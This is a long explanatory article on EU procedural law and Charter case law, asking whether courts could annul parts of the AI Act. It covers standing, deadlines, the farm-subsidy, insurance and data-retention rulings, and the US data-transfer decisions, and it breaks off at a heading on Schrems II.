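# Could EU courts strike down parts of the AI Act for breaching fundamental rights?

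## How an EU law can be struck down, and who can ask for it

The Charter of Fundamental Rights is the EU's bill of rights. It binds the institutions that make EU law, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can declare a law void for breaching it. The Court has done so several times since 2010, including to a law on storing phone records and to decisions that allowed companies to send Europeans' personal data to the United States.

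The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI, sets conditions for many others, and gives officials the power to examine training data and models. Parts of it affect the same rights that the surveillance laws were struck down for breaching. Member states may allow their police to use live face recognition in some circumstances, the Act does not cover AI that states use purely for national security, and inspectors may see material that companies regard as secret and that can contain personal data. Whether a court could strike down any of this depends on the content of the Charter rights and on court procedure, which determines who may bring a challenge and when.

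### The rights at stake

The Charter became binding when the Lisbon Treaty entered into force on 1 December 2009. Koen Lenaerts, then vice-president of the Court of Justice, described it in *Exploring the Limits of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights* (2012) as primary EU law, equal in rank to the EU's two founding treaties. Judges can also use the Charter to review laws adopted before it became binding, including EU acts, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *Scope of application, interpretation and effects of the Charter*.

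Six of the Charter's articles come up often in the cases. Article 7 protects private and family life, home and communications, and Article 8 protects personal data (European Union, 2016). Article 8 is unusually specific for a bill of rights. Anyone who processes personal data must do so fairly, for specified purposes, and on the basis of consent or another ground in law. People have the right to see the data about them and have errors corrected, and an independent authority must check compliance. Article 8 essentially protects human beings, and a company can rely on it only if its official name identifies a person.

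Companies therefore turn to other articles of the Charter. Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business, but only "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices". Article 17 protects property and adds, without further detail, that intellectual property "shall be protected". Article 21 forbids discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age, which matters for any system that sorts people by their faces or personal records. Article 47 gives everyone whose EU rights have been violated an effective remedy before an independent and impartial tribunal, but this is hard to use for people who never learn that a system has flagged them.

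Under Article 51 of the Charter, the EU institutions owe these duties in everything they do, but national governments owe them "only when they are implementing Union law". Much of the argument about national security depends on that condition.

### The proportionality test

None of the six rights is absolute. Article 52(1) sets the conditions on which a law may limit them. Its wording goes back, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Scope and interpretation of rights and principles*, to older rulings of the Court, including disputes over the EU's common agricultural markets. Once the judges have found that a law interferes with a right, they go through the conditions roughly in this order:

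1. A law must lay down the limit. The judges look for rules clear enough that a person can foresee when an authority may act. A practice that rests on internal instructions fails here.
2. The limit must leave the essence of the right intact. If it does not, the analysis ends, because no aim is important enough to rescue it. The Court rarely goes this far.
3. The limit must serve an aim of general interest that the EU recognises, or protect the rights of others. Nearly every law passes. Fighting crime counts, and so does consumer protection.
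4. The limit must be suitable, meaning that it can contribute to the aim. It need not work perfectly.
5. It must be necessary: no gentler measure would do the job as well. For privacy and personal data the Court asks whether the interference is *strictly* necessary, and this is where surveillance laws tend to run into trouble.
6. It must strike a fair balance between the seriousness of the interference and the weight of the aim.

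The judges apply the test more strictly to some rights than to others. They can be severe on privacy (Article 7), especially where a law affects large numbers of people who have done nothing to attract suspicion. They give lawmakers much more discretion over the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16), as the Court explained in *Sky Österreich* (2013), a dispute over the rights to show short news clips of football matches. A company's Article 16 claim is therefore generally harder to win than a privacy claim.

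EU lawmakers write laws with this test in mind. They amended the AI Act with a second regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. Among other things, it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban limits the freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, so recital 14, part of the explanatory preamble, goes through Article 52(1) almost item by item. The ban aims to protect human dignity and the rights of women and children. Its rule on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, made without their consent. Where a system has some other purpose, its provider need only take "reasonable and adequate" precautions. The lawmakers therefore concluded that the ban respects the essence of both freedoms and is proportionate. Courts need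 not accept that conclusion, but the recital gives judges evidence that lawmakers weighed the interests before passing the law, which judges have found missing in some of the laws they annulled.

### Three routes to the judges

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) creates the direct action, in which an applicant sues the institutions that made an act and asks the judges to annul it. The article lists four grounds for annulment (European Union, 2012): the EU lacked the competence to pass the act, it broke an essential procedural requirement, it misused its powers, or it infringed the treaties or a rule of law relating to their application. A breach of the Charter falls under the last ground. Governments challenging EU legislation go straight to the Court of Justice. Companies and individuals start in the lower General Court and can appeal on points of law.

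Under Article 267 TFEU, a person can challenge an EU law through a national court. They sue there, or defend themselves against a fine or a prosecution, and argue that the EU law behind the dispute is invalid. The national judge cannot strike the law down, because the Court of Justice reserved that power to itself in *Foto-Frost* (1987). A judge who shares the doubt must refer the question to the Court of Justice and wait for its answer, while a judge who finds the doubt unfounded may reject it. The litigant can therefore ask for a referral but cannot require one. No deadline runs from the law's publication, and the litigant needs only a genuine dispute that the national court is willing to hear, because the Court of Justice refuses hypothetical questions. Since *TWD* (1994), the Court has also closed this route to anyone who could without any doubt have brought a direct action but missed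 the deadline.

The third possibility, the plea of illegality under Article 277 TFEU, is open to a party already before the EU courts about something else, typically a decision or a fine based on a general law. That party may argue that the general law is unlawful and therefore inapplicable, even if the deadline for challenging it directly has passed (European Union, 2016). For example, if the Commission fines the developer of a large AI model under the AI Act, the developer has two months to challenge the fine. When it does, it may also argue that the article of the AI Act behind the fine breaches the Charter, however many years have passed since the Act was published.

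The outcomes differ more in form than in effect. A successful direct action leads to *annulment*, which makes the act void for everyone, normally from the day it was made. When a national court refers a question, the Court can issue a *declaration of invalidity*. This is formally addressed to the court that asked, but the Court of Justice held in 1981 that every other national court may also treat the act as void. A plea of illegality has a narrower effect, because the judges only refuse to apply the general law in that case and annul the decision based on it. The law remains in force, although an institution could hardly keep enforcing it as before. The Court can also strike down only part of an act, or keep the effects of an act it strikes down in place for a time.

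### Who may sue directly

Member states, the European Parliament, the Council (where national ministers sit) and the Commission have the easiest access. They may bring a direct action against any EU law without showing that it harms them. A government may even challenge a law that its own minister voted for. The Court of Auditors, the European Central Bank and the Committee of the Regions may sue only to protect their own prerogatives. According to *The Power of Procedure* (2024), a chapter in a book edited by Melanie Fink, the usual justification is that governments and institutions represent the public interest, whereas a private applicant should not too easily override legislation that serves the general interest.

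Any other person or company may challenge only a decision addressed to it, a "regulatory act" that concerns it directly and needs no further implementing measures, or any other act that is of "direct and individual concern" to it. The AI Act has no individual addressee. It is not a regulatory act either, because the Court ruled in *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013), a challenge by Inuit groups and seal traders to the EU's ban on seal products, that the term excludes legislation. That leaves the third category, and the Court has defined individual concern very narrowly since *Plaumann* (1963). An applicant has to stand out from everyone else, present and future, almost as if the act had named them. In *Plaumann*, the Court held that a German importer of clementines could not challenge a decision on customs duties because anybody could start importing clementines.

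Under that definition, an AI developer does not qualify merely because the AI Act regulates AI developers, since others could enter the trade at any time. A woman who walks past a police camera every morning has an even weaker claim, because everybody else in the street is in the same position. The same chapter in Fink's book discusses the legal scholar Krajewski's observation that the system favours businesses, which often receive decisions addressed to them, over individuals and campaign groups. According to the chapter, applicants brought 7,586 annulment actions in the General Court between December 2009 and the end of 2022. The judges annulled an EU act in 1,307 of them and dismissed 1,100 as inadmissible. Around 830 actions included fundamental-rights arguments, and 312 cases in which such arguments played a part ended in annulment. The chapter puts those 312 at 64% of all annulments,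 but by its own totals the figure should be about 24%.

These figures are a poor guide to whether a Charter challenge to a whole law would succeed. Most of the rights arguments came from people and firms challenging EU sanctions imposed on them, and they mostly concerned procedure, such as the right to a defence. Privacy, data protection and non-discrimination came up in only a few cases.

Digital Rights Ireland, a non-profit company that defends civil liberties online, tested the barrier in 2016. On 16 September it asked the General Court to annul the Commission's Privacy Shield decision, adopted on 12 July, which allowed American companies to receive personal data from Europe if they signed up to a set of privacy principles. Seven governments, including that of the United States, applied to join on the Commission's side, along with Microsoft and a software industry association, while four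 French groups applied to join on the other. None of them got to argue about surveillance, because on 22 November 2017 the General Court (2017) dismissed the action as inadmissible, without a hearing.

The judges found that Digital Rights Ireland itself had nothing to gain from the annulment of Privacy Shield. It had argued that it owned a phone and a computer, so its own data might end up in America. But a company has no personal data in the legal sense, and this one's name did not identify any person. It had also argued that it was responsible for the supporters' data it handled. But Privacy Shield only allowed it to send data to certain American firms and imposed no duty on it, so losing that permission would bring it no advantage. Finally, it feared that its email provider might transfer those data and so put it in breach of its own legal obligations. The judges replied that a transfer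 that followed the rules in force could not put it in breach.

The company could not sue on behalf of others either. It was not an association, so it could not use the case law that sometimes lets associations sue for their members, and it had no mandate from its supporters. EU law does not in principle allow anyone to sue only in the public interest. The company's lack of a legal interest in suing was enough to end the case, so the judges did not consider individual concern. A citizen with data of her own might have shown an interest, but she would still have had to show individual concern. Less than three years later, the Court of Justice declared the same Privacy Shield decision invalid, on a question from the Irish High Court in a dispute that had started with one man's complaint.

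### The deadline, worked out

Article 263 allows two months for a direct action, counted from publication if the act is published. The General Court's rules of procedure, as consolidated in August 2024, make this period longer in practice (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024). It starts at the end of the fourteenth day after publication in the Official Journal, and every applicant gets ten extra days "on account of distance", wherever they live. If the last day falls on a weekend or an official holiday, the period runs to the end of the next working day. Court holidays do not suspend it. The Court of Justice's own rules, which govern actions by governments against legislation, contain the same provisions.

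| Step | AI Act | AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Publication in the Official Journal | 12 July 2024 | 24 July 2026 |
| End of the fourteenth day after that | 26 July 2024 | 7 August 2026 |
| Two months later | 26 September 2024 | 7 October 2026 |
| Ten days for distance | 6 October 2024, a Sunday | 17 October 2026, a Saturday |
| Last day to sue | Monday 7 October 2024 | Monday 19 October 2026 |

Both periods are over. Up to early December 2026, there were no press or web reports of a direct action against either act by a government, an EU institution or anyone else. Only the Court's register could confirm whether one was filed, since an action dismissed early as inadmissible might get little news coverage. The first cases involving the AI Act have begun to arrive, but the lack of reported direct actions suggests that no government thought the Charter objections were worth a lawsuit, or at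 least not against a law the Council had just approved.

An amendment reopens only part of a law to challenge. The Court accepted in 2007 that a new action may target an amended provision together with others that form a whole with it, even if the amending act left those others unchanged. This gave potential applicants a second, narrower chance to challenge the AI Act in the summer and autumn of 2026, but that period has also ended. Any Charter challenge to the Act must now come through a national court or a plea of illegality, unless the EU amends the Act again.

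### What the AI Act contains, and when it applies

The Act sorts AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices. One of them, with exceptions, is police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places, which means identifying people live and at a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. "High-risk" systems are legal but must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products.

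The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) was originally due to take effect in stages up to August 2027. The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply.

| Part of the Act | What it covers | Main enforcers | Applies from |
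|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | Social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, live face recognition by police (with exceptions) and others | National authorities | 2 February 2025; the ban on sexual-image and child-abuse generators from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk by use | Remote biometric identification, hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and others | National authorities, with the AI Office for some systems | 2 December 2027 |
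| High-risk by product | AI safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts | National authorities | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | Technical documentation, a summary of training content, risk assessment for the most capable models | AI Office only | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

The AI Office is a department of the European Commission. Under the AI Omnibus, it also has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group makes both. The Commission also supervises AI built into the very largest online platforms and search engines. A big developer's chatbot is therefore usually supervised by the Commission, and a hospital's triage software by a national authority.

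That division determines where a dispute would start. A company that receives a fine or an order from the Commission is its addressee, so it can go directly to the General Court and add a plea of illegality. A company facing action by a national authority, or a person whom the police have identified by facial recognition, has to persuade a national judge to ask the Court of Justice whether the law is valid.

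The Act's timetable also affects when a case can arise. Few disputes about the high-risk duties, which include the conditions on police use of face recognition on *recorded* footage, can arise before December 2027. Even then, the duties will not cover systems already on the market unless their makers change the design significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which providers and public authorities must bring into line by 2 August 2030. The bans and the duties for general-purpose models already apply, so a case about them could arise at any time.

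### Too little protection, or too much intrusion

Some critics think the AI Act protects people too little. They would point to its exceptions for live face recognition, or to Article 2(3), which excludes AI that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and they would rely on Articles 7, 8, 21 and 47 of the Charter. Companies are more likely to complain that the Act intrudes too far, because inspectors can demand their data, documents and in some cases access to the model. They would rely on Articles 16 and 17 of the Charter, on Article 7 where officials enter premises or read correspondence, and on Article 47 if they cannot contest a demand in time.

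A complaint that the law gives too little protection is hard to frame, because the claimant has to show that the EU itself interferes with a right, and a lawmaker who merely declines to forbid something may not be interfering. The remedy is also difficult, because annulling the whole ban on live face recognition for having exceptions that are too wide would leave people with less protection than before. The claimant therefore needs the judges to remove the exceptions and keep the rest. Such a claimant will seldom have an EU decision addressed to them, so the case depends on a national judge referring the question to the EU Court of Justice.

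An order to hand over training data, by contrast, plainly limits a company's freedom, and it is addressed to that company, dated and open to challenge in a particular court. Companies have more difficulty with the proportionality test, because courts give commercial interests less weight than privacy.

People whose photographs, posts or medical notes are in the training data have their own complaint under Articles 7 and 8 when an official looks at that data, but few of them will ever know. The company that holds the data will usually be the only one able to object, and a company has no personal data of its own to defend, as Digital Rights Ireland found.

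## 2010 to 2014: the first EU laws to fall under the Charter

Within five years of the Charter becoming binding, the Court of Justice used it to strike down all or part of three EU laws, on farm subsidies, insurance premiums and phone records. National courts referred all three cases to it, and such referrals are the main route still open to critics of the AI Act.

### Farm subsidies: the duty to consider milder options

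In 2007 EU lawmakers ordered member states to publish, every year, the name of everyone who received money from two agricultural funds and the amount they got. The aim was to let taxpayers see where farm money goes. A Commission regulation required each country to run a single website with a search tool, show each recipient's municipality and, where available, postcode, and keep the information up for two years.

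A farming partnership in the German state of Hesse, Volker und Markus Schecke, and a full-time farmer, Hartmut Eifert, sued to keep their details off the site. They said that subsidies made up 30% to 70% of recipients' income, so strangers could draw conclusions about what they earned, and that anonymous statistics would be enough to inform the public. The administrative court in Wiesbaden agreed that the rule looked excessive and asked the Court of Justice whether it was valid.

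Hesse argued that the farmers had consented, since the application form mentioned publication. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *Volker und Markus Schecke and Eifert* (2010). The applicants had declared only that they were "aware" of the rule, and the legislation did not rely on consent. The court also held that publishing a named person's income interferes with private life, even if the income comes from a business.

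The rule then passed most of the proportionality test. It had a clear legal basis, and publication would serve the legitimate aim of transparency. It failed on necessity. The judges held that the Council and the Commission should have checked whether a shorter list would be enough, for example one that named people only above a certain amount of aid, or according to how often or for how long they had received it. The preamble declared general publication proportionate, but nothing showed that the institutions had compared it with a less intrusive option.

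The institutions argued that a list of only large recipients would mislead taxpayers into thinking that there were no small ones. The judges saw no reason why citizens would get a false picture if the website gave other information about the remaining recipients alongside the names. They said transparency had no "automatic priority" over data protection, even with important economic interests at stake.

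A better impact assessment would not necessarily have saved the rule, because the judges also found that milder measures were conceivable and would still have served its aim.

The judges struck down only part of the law. The duty to publish became invalid for natural persons to the extent that it required naming all of them without distinguishing by the amount, frequency, type or duration of aid. It remained valid for companies and other legal persons, even those whose names identify a person and which can therefore rely on Articles 7 and 8. The judges reasoned that companies already have heavier duties to publish information about themselves, and that authorities could not be expected to check every company name for this. An AI developer that objected to disclosure on privacy grounds would face the same reasoning. The judges also ruled out any challenge to the effects of lists that authorities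 had already published.

### Insurance premiums: an exception that defeats its own law

The next provision to be struck down was an exception, so the case is the closest precedent for challenging the AI Act's exceptions for police face recognition. The exception was in a 2004 directive (a type of EU law that member states must carry out through their own legislation) against sex discrimination in the sale of goods and services. Article 5(1) barred insurers from setting different premiums or benefits based on sex in new contracts after 21 December 2007.

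Article 5(2) allowed governments to opt out. A member state whose law did not yet require unisex prices could decide, before the same date, to permit proportionate differences where sex was a determining factor in the risk and accurate, published statistics supported them. It had to review that choice after five years. Belgium used the option for life insurance only. In June 2008 the consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law in the country's Constitutional Court, which asked the Court of Justice whether Article 5(2) was valid.

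All the governments that took part in the case defended the exception, as did the Council and the Commission. The Commission's position was odd. Its original proposal had contained no such exception, and it had called sex-based premiums incompatible with equal treatment. Advocate General Juliane Kokott (2010), in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, called the reversal "astonishing" and noted that the Commission could not plausibly explain it. (An Advocate General is a member of the Court who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide. They are free to ignore it.)

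The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2013) on 1 March 2011, reaching its result in only a few paragraphs. The EU legislature decides when to act for equality between men and women, but once it acts, the measure must contribute "in a coherent manner" to its intended aim. Lawmakers may still provide for transitional periods or "derogations of limited scope", so they could have phased in unisex premiums, given how widely insurers used sex to set prices. However, Article 5(2) had no end date. Governments had to review their choice after five years but did not have to give it up, so the unequal treatment could "persist indefinitely".

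Equality law requires the same treatment only for people in comparable situations. The Council argued that men and women may not be in comparable situations when they buy insurance, because their risks may differ. The judges answered that whether two situations are comparable depends on the subject and purpose of the measure that distinguishes between them. For insurance, the purpose of this directive was unisex premiums, and its preamble described the opt-outs as "exemptions" from that rule. The lawmakers had therefore already treated men and women as comparable. An open-ended exemption worked against that aim, and it breached Article 21 of the Charter and Article 23, which requires equality between women and men in all areas.

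The exception to the unisex rule became invalid on 21 December 2012, after a transition period, but the rule stayed in force. Someone challenging the exceptions to the ban on live face recognition would want the same outcome, with the exceptions struck down and the ban left in place.

The reasoning is narrower than that result suggests, and it would not carry over easily:

- **Time.** What troubled the judges was the missing end date. The AI Act's exceptions for live face recognition have no end date either, and a duty to review a rule evidently does not count as one. But the judgment leaves room for derogations of limited scope, and the Act's defenders would say that a closed list of police purposes, with conditions attached, is one. The judges did not rule on whether a narrow exception may be permanent.
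- **Aim.** The directive had one purpose, and the exception contradicted it. The AI Act is meant to support innovation and the single market as well as to protect fundamental rights, so a court could see an exception as a compromise among its aims. A claimant would do better to argue from the purpose of the ban on live face recognition itself.
- **The right at stake.** The judges compared two groups and never went through the Article 52(1) test. Privacy claims do not depend on a comparison. The claimant has to show an interference, and the other side then has to justify it.

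Kokott wrote in her opinion that the EU may not authorise member states to take measures that infringe fundamental rights, even if, as in Article 5(2), it merely gives governments a choice. That helps a claimant who objects that the AI Act leaves face recognition to national law. But she also thought that the Council could in principle have left insurance out of the directive, provided it did not act arbitrarily. Once it had chosen to legislate on insurance, its rules had to satisfy the Charter in full. On that view, the national security exclusion in Article 2(3) of the AI Act, which puts a whole field outside the Act, is harder to attack than an exception inside a ban.

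This approach leaves lawmakers who promise broad protection and then add exceptions more exposed to legal challenge than lawmakers who promise little. It therefore gives drafters a reason to state modest aims, a problem the judges did not discuss.

### Phone records: safeguards in the law itself

The Wiesbaden court had also challenged the Data Retention Directive in its questions about farm subsidies. It argued that citizens who looked up subsidies online would have their own internet use recorded. The Court of Justice declined to answer because the farmers' dispute did not concern visitors to the website. It did not strike down the directive until 8 April 2014.

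EU lawmakers had adopted the Data Retention Directive in March 2006, after the terrorist attacks in Madrid and London. Phone and internet companies had to keep records of who contacted whom, when, for how long, with what equipment and, for mobile phones, from where. They did not keep the content of calls or messages. Each state chose how long companies had to keep the records, between six months and two years, so that national authorities could use them to investigate serious crime.

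Digital Rights Ireland, the company that later failed to get a hearing on Privacy Shield, sued in the Irish High Court on 11 August 2006. It said it owned a mobile phone, registered that June. The judge thought that storing communications data could interfere with a person's rights even if nobody used the data, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-293/12, Digital Rights Ireland*. Ireland's government was by then also challenging the directive, but on the ground that it had the wrong basis in the treaties. The Court of Justice rejected that action without deciding the privacy question. In Austria, the government of the province of Carinthia and more than 11,000 individuals brought a parallel case to the Constitutional Court. Both national courts asked the Court of Justice whether the directive was valid.

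In *Digital Rights Ireland Ltd v Minister for Communications, Marine and Natural Resources* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated storing the records and giving the authorities access to them as two separate interferences with Article 7. Taken together, such records can reveal where people live, where they go and whom they know, so making companies keep them affects private life even if the police never look and no one suffers for it. An official who opens the records intrudes further. The legislature therefore has to justify storage and access separately, and strict rules on one cannot make up for excess in the other. The same reasoning applies beyond telephone records. If a company collects photographs to train a model and an inspector later examines them, the inspection would need its own justification, however lawful the collection was.

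The judges held that the directive did not damage the essence of the rights, because it did not cover the content of communications and contained some principles of data security. They accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that retaining data was suitable for it, even though criminals could use anonymous channels outside the directive. But because the interference was so wide and serious, the legislature had little discretion and the judges reviewed its choices strictly. They required "clear and precise rules" on the scope and application of the measure, and minimum safeguards against abuse and unlawful access. The need for such safeguards was greater because computers processed the data automatically. The directive fell short of this standard in six ways.

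| Defect | What the judges found |
|---|---|
| Everyone covered | It applied to all subscribers and all common means of communication, "practically the entire European population", including people whose communications national law protects as professional secrets |
| No link to crime | The records did not have to relate to any threat, period, area or group of suspects |
| No limits on access | Each state defined "serious crime" for itself, and no objective criterion limited how many officials could see the data or what they could use them for |
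| No prior review | Authorities did not need approval from a court or independent body before looking |
| Undifferentiated storage periods | The six-month minimum applied to every type of record, however useful, and states needed no objective criteria for choosing a longer period |
| Weak data security | Companies could take cost into account, nothing guaranteed irreversible destruction, and the data could leave the EU, out of reach of the independent supervision that Article 8 requires |

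The governments could have replied that several of these gaps were for national law to fill, since the directive told each state to set its own conditions for access. Advocate General Pedro Cruz Villalón had addressed that argument in his opinion of December 2013. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, he said that when the EU legislature imposes obligations that seriously interfere with citizens' rights, it must "assume its share of responsibility" by defining at least the principles that govern the guarantees. In his view, it cannot leave that work to national parliaments or to the judges who later review how the law operates. *Challenging data retention directive* (2013), a legal blog post, quotes a passage in which he argued that doing so would make Article 51 of the Charter, which binds the EU institutions themselves, meaningless.

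The judges took the same approach but did not require EU lawmakers to write every detail. They noted that, on access and security, the directive did not even specifically require member states to set the necessary limits. An EU law can apparently leave the details to national parliaments if it specifies what they must provide.

How far this applies to the AI Act depends on what each provision does. The Data Retention Directive required data to be stored, whereas the AI Act only lets governments permit live face recognition. The Act's defenders could therefore argue that the safeguards belong in the national law authorising the cameras. The obvious reply is Kokott's point about authorisation. The defenders' argument is weaker for inspections, because the Act itself gives officials the power to demand data.

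Unlike the insurance ruling, this one had no transition period. *Privacy Is More Than Just a Seven-Letter Word*, a case note on the judgment, points out that the directive was therefore invalid from the day it entered into force. Disputes over national retention laws were separate and lasted for years.

Some critics of the directive also had doubts about the Court's reasoning. Zuiderveen Borgesius and Arnbak (2025), in *New Data Security Requirements and the Proceduralization of Mass Surveillance Law*, a paper that dates from 2015, welcomed the new security standard, which requires protection to match the quantity and sensitivity of the data and the risk of unlawful access. But they worried that the Court had listed missing procedures without condemning mass surveillance as such, so well-funded agencies could add those procedures and go on watching millions of innocent people.

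The text supports them up to a point. The judges never said which of the six defects would have been enough on its own to invalidate the law, and a drafter could fix most of them. But two of the defects, covering everyone and requiring no link to crime, concern the law's reach, which added procedures would not narrow. The Court of Justice of the European Union took the stricter reading in 2016, in *Tele2 Sverige*, when it held that EU law precludes national legislation requiring "general and indiscriminate retention of data". A similar objection could be made to live face recognition, because a camera has to scan every passer-by to find the one person the police want, even if a judge has carefully approved the search.

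### What later courts and lawmakers took from the rulings

The farm subsidy and phone record cases have become standard citations. In its 2020 judgment in *Privacy International*, about British surveillance powers, the Court of Justice of the European Union relied on both for the strict necessity test and for lawmakers' duty to balance their aim against the rights affected. It used the same wording in *La Quadrature du Net*, decided the same day.

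Drafters adopted similar requirements. Article 23(2) of the 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires any law that restricts people's data rights to specify, where relevant, the purposes of the processing, the categories of data, the scope of the restrictions and the safeguards against abuse. The Court of Justice has since quoted this provision. The AI Act's provisions on live face recognition cover more of the 2014 list, requiring limits on time, place and persons, and prior authorisation by a court or an independent authority.

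A court that reviews an EU law of this kind is now likely to ask:

1. Are the rules clear and precise enough to show how far the intrusion can go?
2. Do the people and data covered have some connection with the aim?
3. Did the lawmakers compare the measure with gentler ones, and does anything on record show it?
4. Does the law limit who may use the data and for what, or at least oblige member states to do so?
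5. Must a court or independent body approve access beforehand?
6. Do storage periods follow objective criteria, and does anyone have to destroy the data afterwards?
7. Does the security match the quantity and sensitivity of the data, under independent supervision?
8. Do the law's exceptions fit its own aim, or could they defeat it indefinitely?

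## 2015 to 2026: the rulings on sending personal data abroad

One of the six defects in the Data Retention Directive was that it let phone companies store the records outside the EU. From 2015 the Court of Justice also applied the Charter to other transfers of personal data abroad. It struck down two Commission decisions that let companies send data to the United States, and it stopped a draft treaty with Canada on sharing airline passengers' data. In September 2025 the General Court upheld a third decision on the United States, and an appeal followed.

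### How data can lawfully leave the EU

Companies could easily evade EU privacy rules if they could move their records to a country without comparable ones. The GDPR, like the 1995 directive before it, therefore forbids companies to send personal data out of the EU unless they meet one of several conditions. The easiest to meet is an *adequacy decision*, in which the Commission examines another country's law and practice and declares that the country ensures an adequate level of protection. Companies may then send data there without further authorisation, as Malta's data protection regulator explained in *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025). Before deciding, the Commission has to consider when public authorities can obtain the data, whether people have effective remedies, and whether an independent regulator enforces the rules.

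The Commission has never declared the United States as a whole adequate. Its decisions cover only American organisations that publicly commit to a set of privacy principles, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can enforce against them. More than 3,700 had joined the current scheme by November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Where no adequacy decision applies, companies mostly rely on *standard contractual clauses*, terms written by the Commission that the sender and the foreign recipient both sign.

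An adequacy decision is an unusual EU act for a court to review because it is a finding about a non-EU country's law, which can change without any action by the EU.

| Decision on the United States | Adopted | Route to the judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour | July 2000 | Question from the Irish High Court | Invalid on 6 October 2015, after 15 years |
| Privacy Shield | July 2016 | Direct action by Digital Rights Ireland, inadmissible; then a question from the Irish High Court | Invalid on 16 July 2020, after four years |
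| Data Privacy Framework | July 2023 | Direct action by Philippe Latombe | Upheld on 3 September 2025; appeal undecided on 19 November 2026 |

### Schrems I: "essentially equivalent" protection

Max Schrems, an Austrian law student who used Facebook, complained to the Irish data protection regulator in June 2013. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had just disclosed the agency's surveillance programmes, and Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending European users' data to American servers. The regulator refused to investigate because it had no evidence that the agency had looked at Schrems's own data, and because the Commission had already decided that the Safe Harbour scheme gave adequate protection to data sent to the US. The Irish High Court asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision prevented the regulator from investigating.

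The Court of Justice held in *Schrems* (2015), usually called *Schrems I*, that the Commission's Safe Harbour decision did not stop national regulators from examining complaints about data transfers, and that they must do so with care. A regulator cannot set the Commission's decision aside, but national law must allow it to take its doubts to a court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice. The judges then went further than the Irish court had asked and reviewed Safe Harbour itself.

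The 1995 directive required "adequate" protection without defining the word. The judges held that a foreign country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to what the directive, read together with the Charter, guarantees inside the EU. The country need not copy EU law and may choose its own means, as long as they prove effective in practice. The Commission must therefore check periodically whether its finding of adequacy still holds. A court reviewing the decision must also take account of events since its adoption, which matters a good deal for the current litigation.

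Safe Harbour bound the companies that joined it but not the American authorities. Companies had to disregard its principles where they conflicted with US national security or law enforcement requirements. The Commission's decision contained no finding that American law limited this interference with people's rights or offered any remedy against it. The judges relied on 2013 reports in which the Commission had said that US authorities could use the transferred data beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the people affected had no redress.

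They also found that such laws would breach the *essence* of a right, which they had not found with the Data Retention Directive. Legislation that gives authorities generalised access to the *content* of electronic communications breaches the essence of Article 7 because it leaves nothing of the confidentiality that the article protects. Similarly, a law that gives people no legal means to see data about them, or to have it corrected or erased, removes the right to a remedy in Article 47 rather than merely restricting it.

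However, the judges did not examine American surveillance law in detail. They formally invalidated the decision because the Commission had never stated that the United States in fact ensured adequate protection. The passages on the essence of fundamental rights are therefore better authority on what kind of law would fail than on whether American law would.

### Opinion 1/15: machines that pick out suspects

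The EU and Canada had meanwhile negotiated an agreement under which airlines would send Canada the booking records of passengers flying there from the EU. Before the EU concluded it, the European Parliament used its power under Article 218(11) TFEU to ask the Court of Justice whether the agreement was compatible with EU law. In *Opinion 1/15* (2017), the Court answered that the EU could not conclude the agreement in its existing form.

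The judges accepted that airlines could send data on every passenger, because every traveller has to go through Canadian border control anyway and the records make those checks quicker and better targeted. But they rejected the transfer of sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, and found several categories of data too vaguely described. Canada could not generally use the records during a passenger's stay without prior approval by a court or independent body. After the passenger left, it could keep the records only if objective evidence suggested that the passenger might pose a risk. The draft agreement would have allowed storage for five years.

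Canada meant to run the records through software before the plane landed, comparing them with databases and with pre-set models of what a suspicious traveller looks like. The judges noted that such analysis has a significant margin of error, because it works on unverified data and general patterns. They set these conditions:

- The models and criteria must be specific and reliable enough to single out people who might be under a "reasonable suspicion" of terrorism or serious transnational crime.
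- They must not discriminate.
- The databases must be reliable and up to date, and limited to those Canada uses against terrorism and serious transnational crime.
- A human being must re-examine each positive match individually before the authorities take any measure against the passenger.
- The joint reviews of the agreement must check whether the models are still reliable and current, using statistics and international research.

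These are the most specific demands on automated analysis in the transfer cases, and they apply readily to face recognition, which also compares many people with a list and makes mistakes. Article 5(3) of the AI Act contains a version of the fourth condition, barring police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the output of live face recognition. The Act is weaker on the first condition. However, the judges did not set an acceptable error rate or say how thorough the human check has to be. An officer who confirms a match in a few seconds could arguably satisfy the wording of the opinion, and this is probably the opinion's largest gap.

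### Schrems II: surveillance law and a powerless ombudsperson

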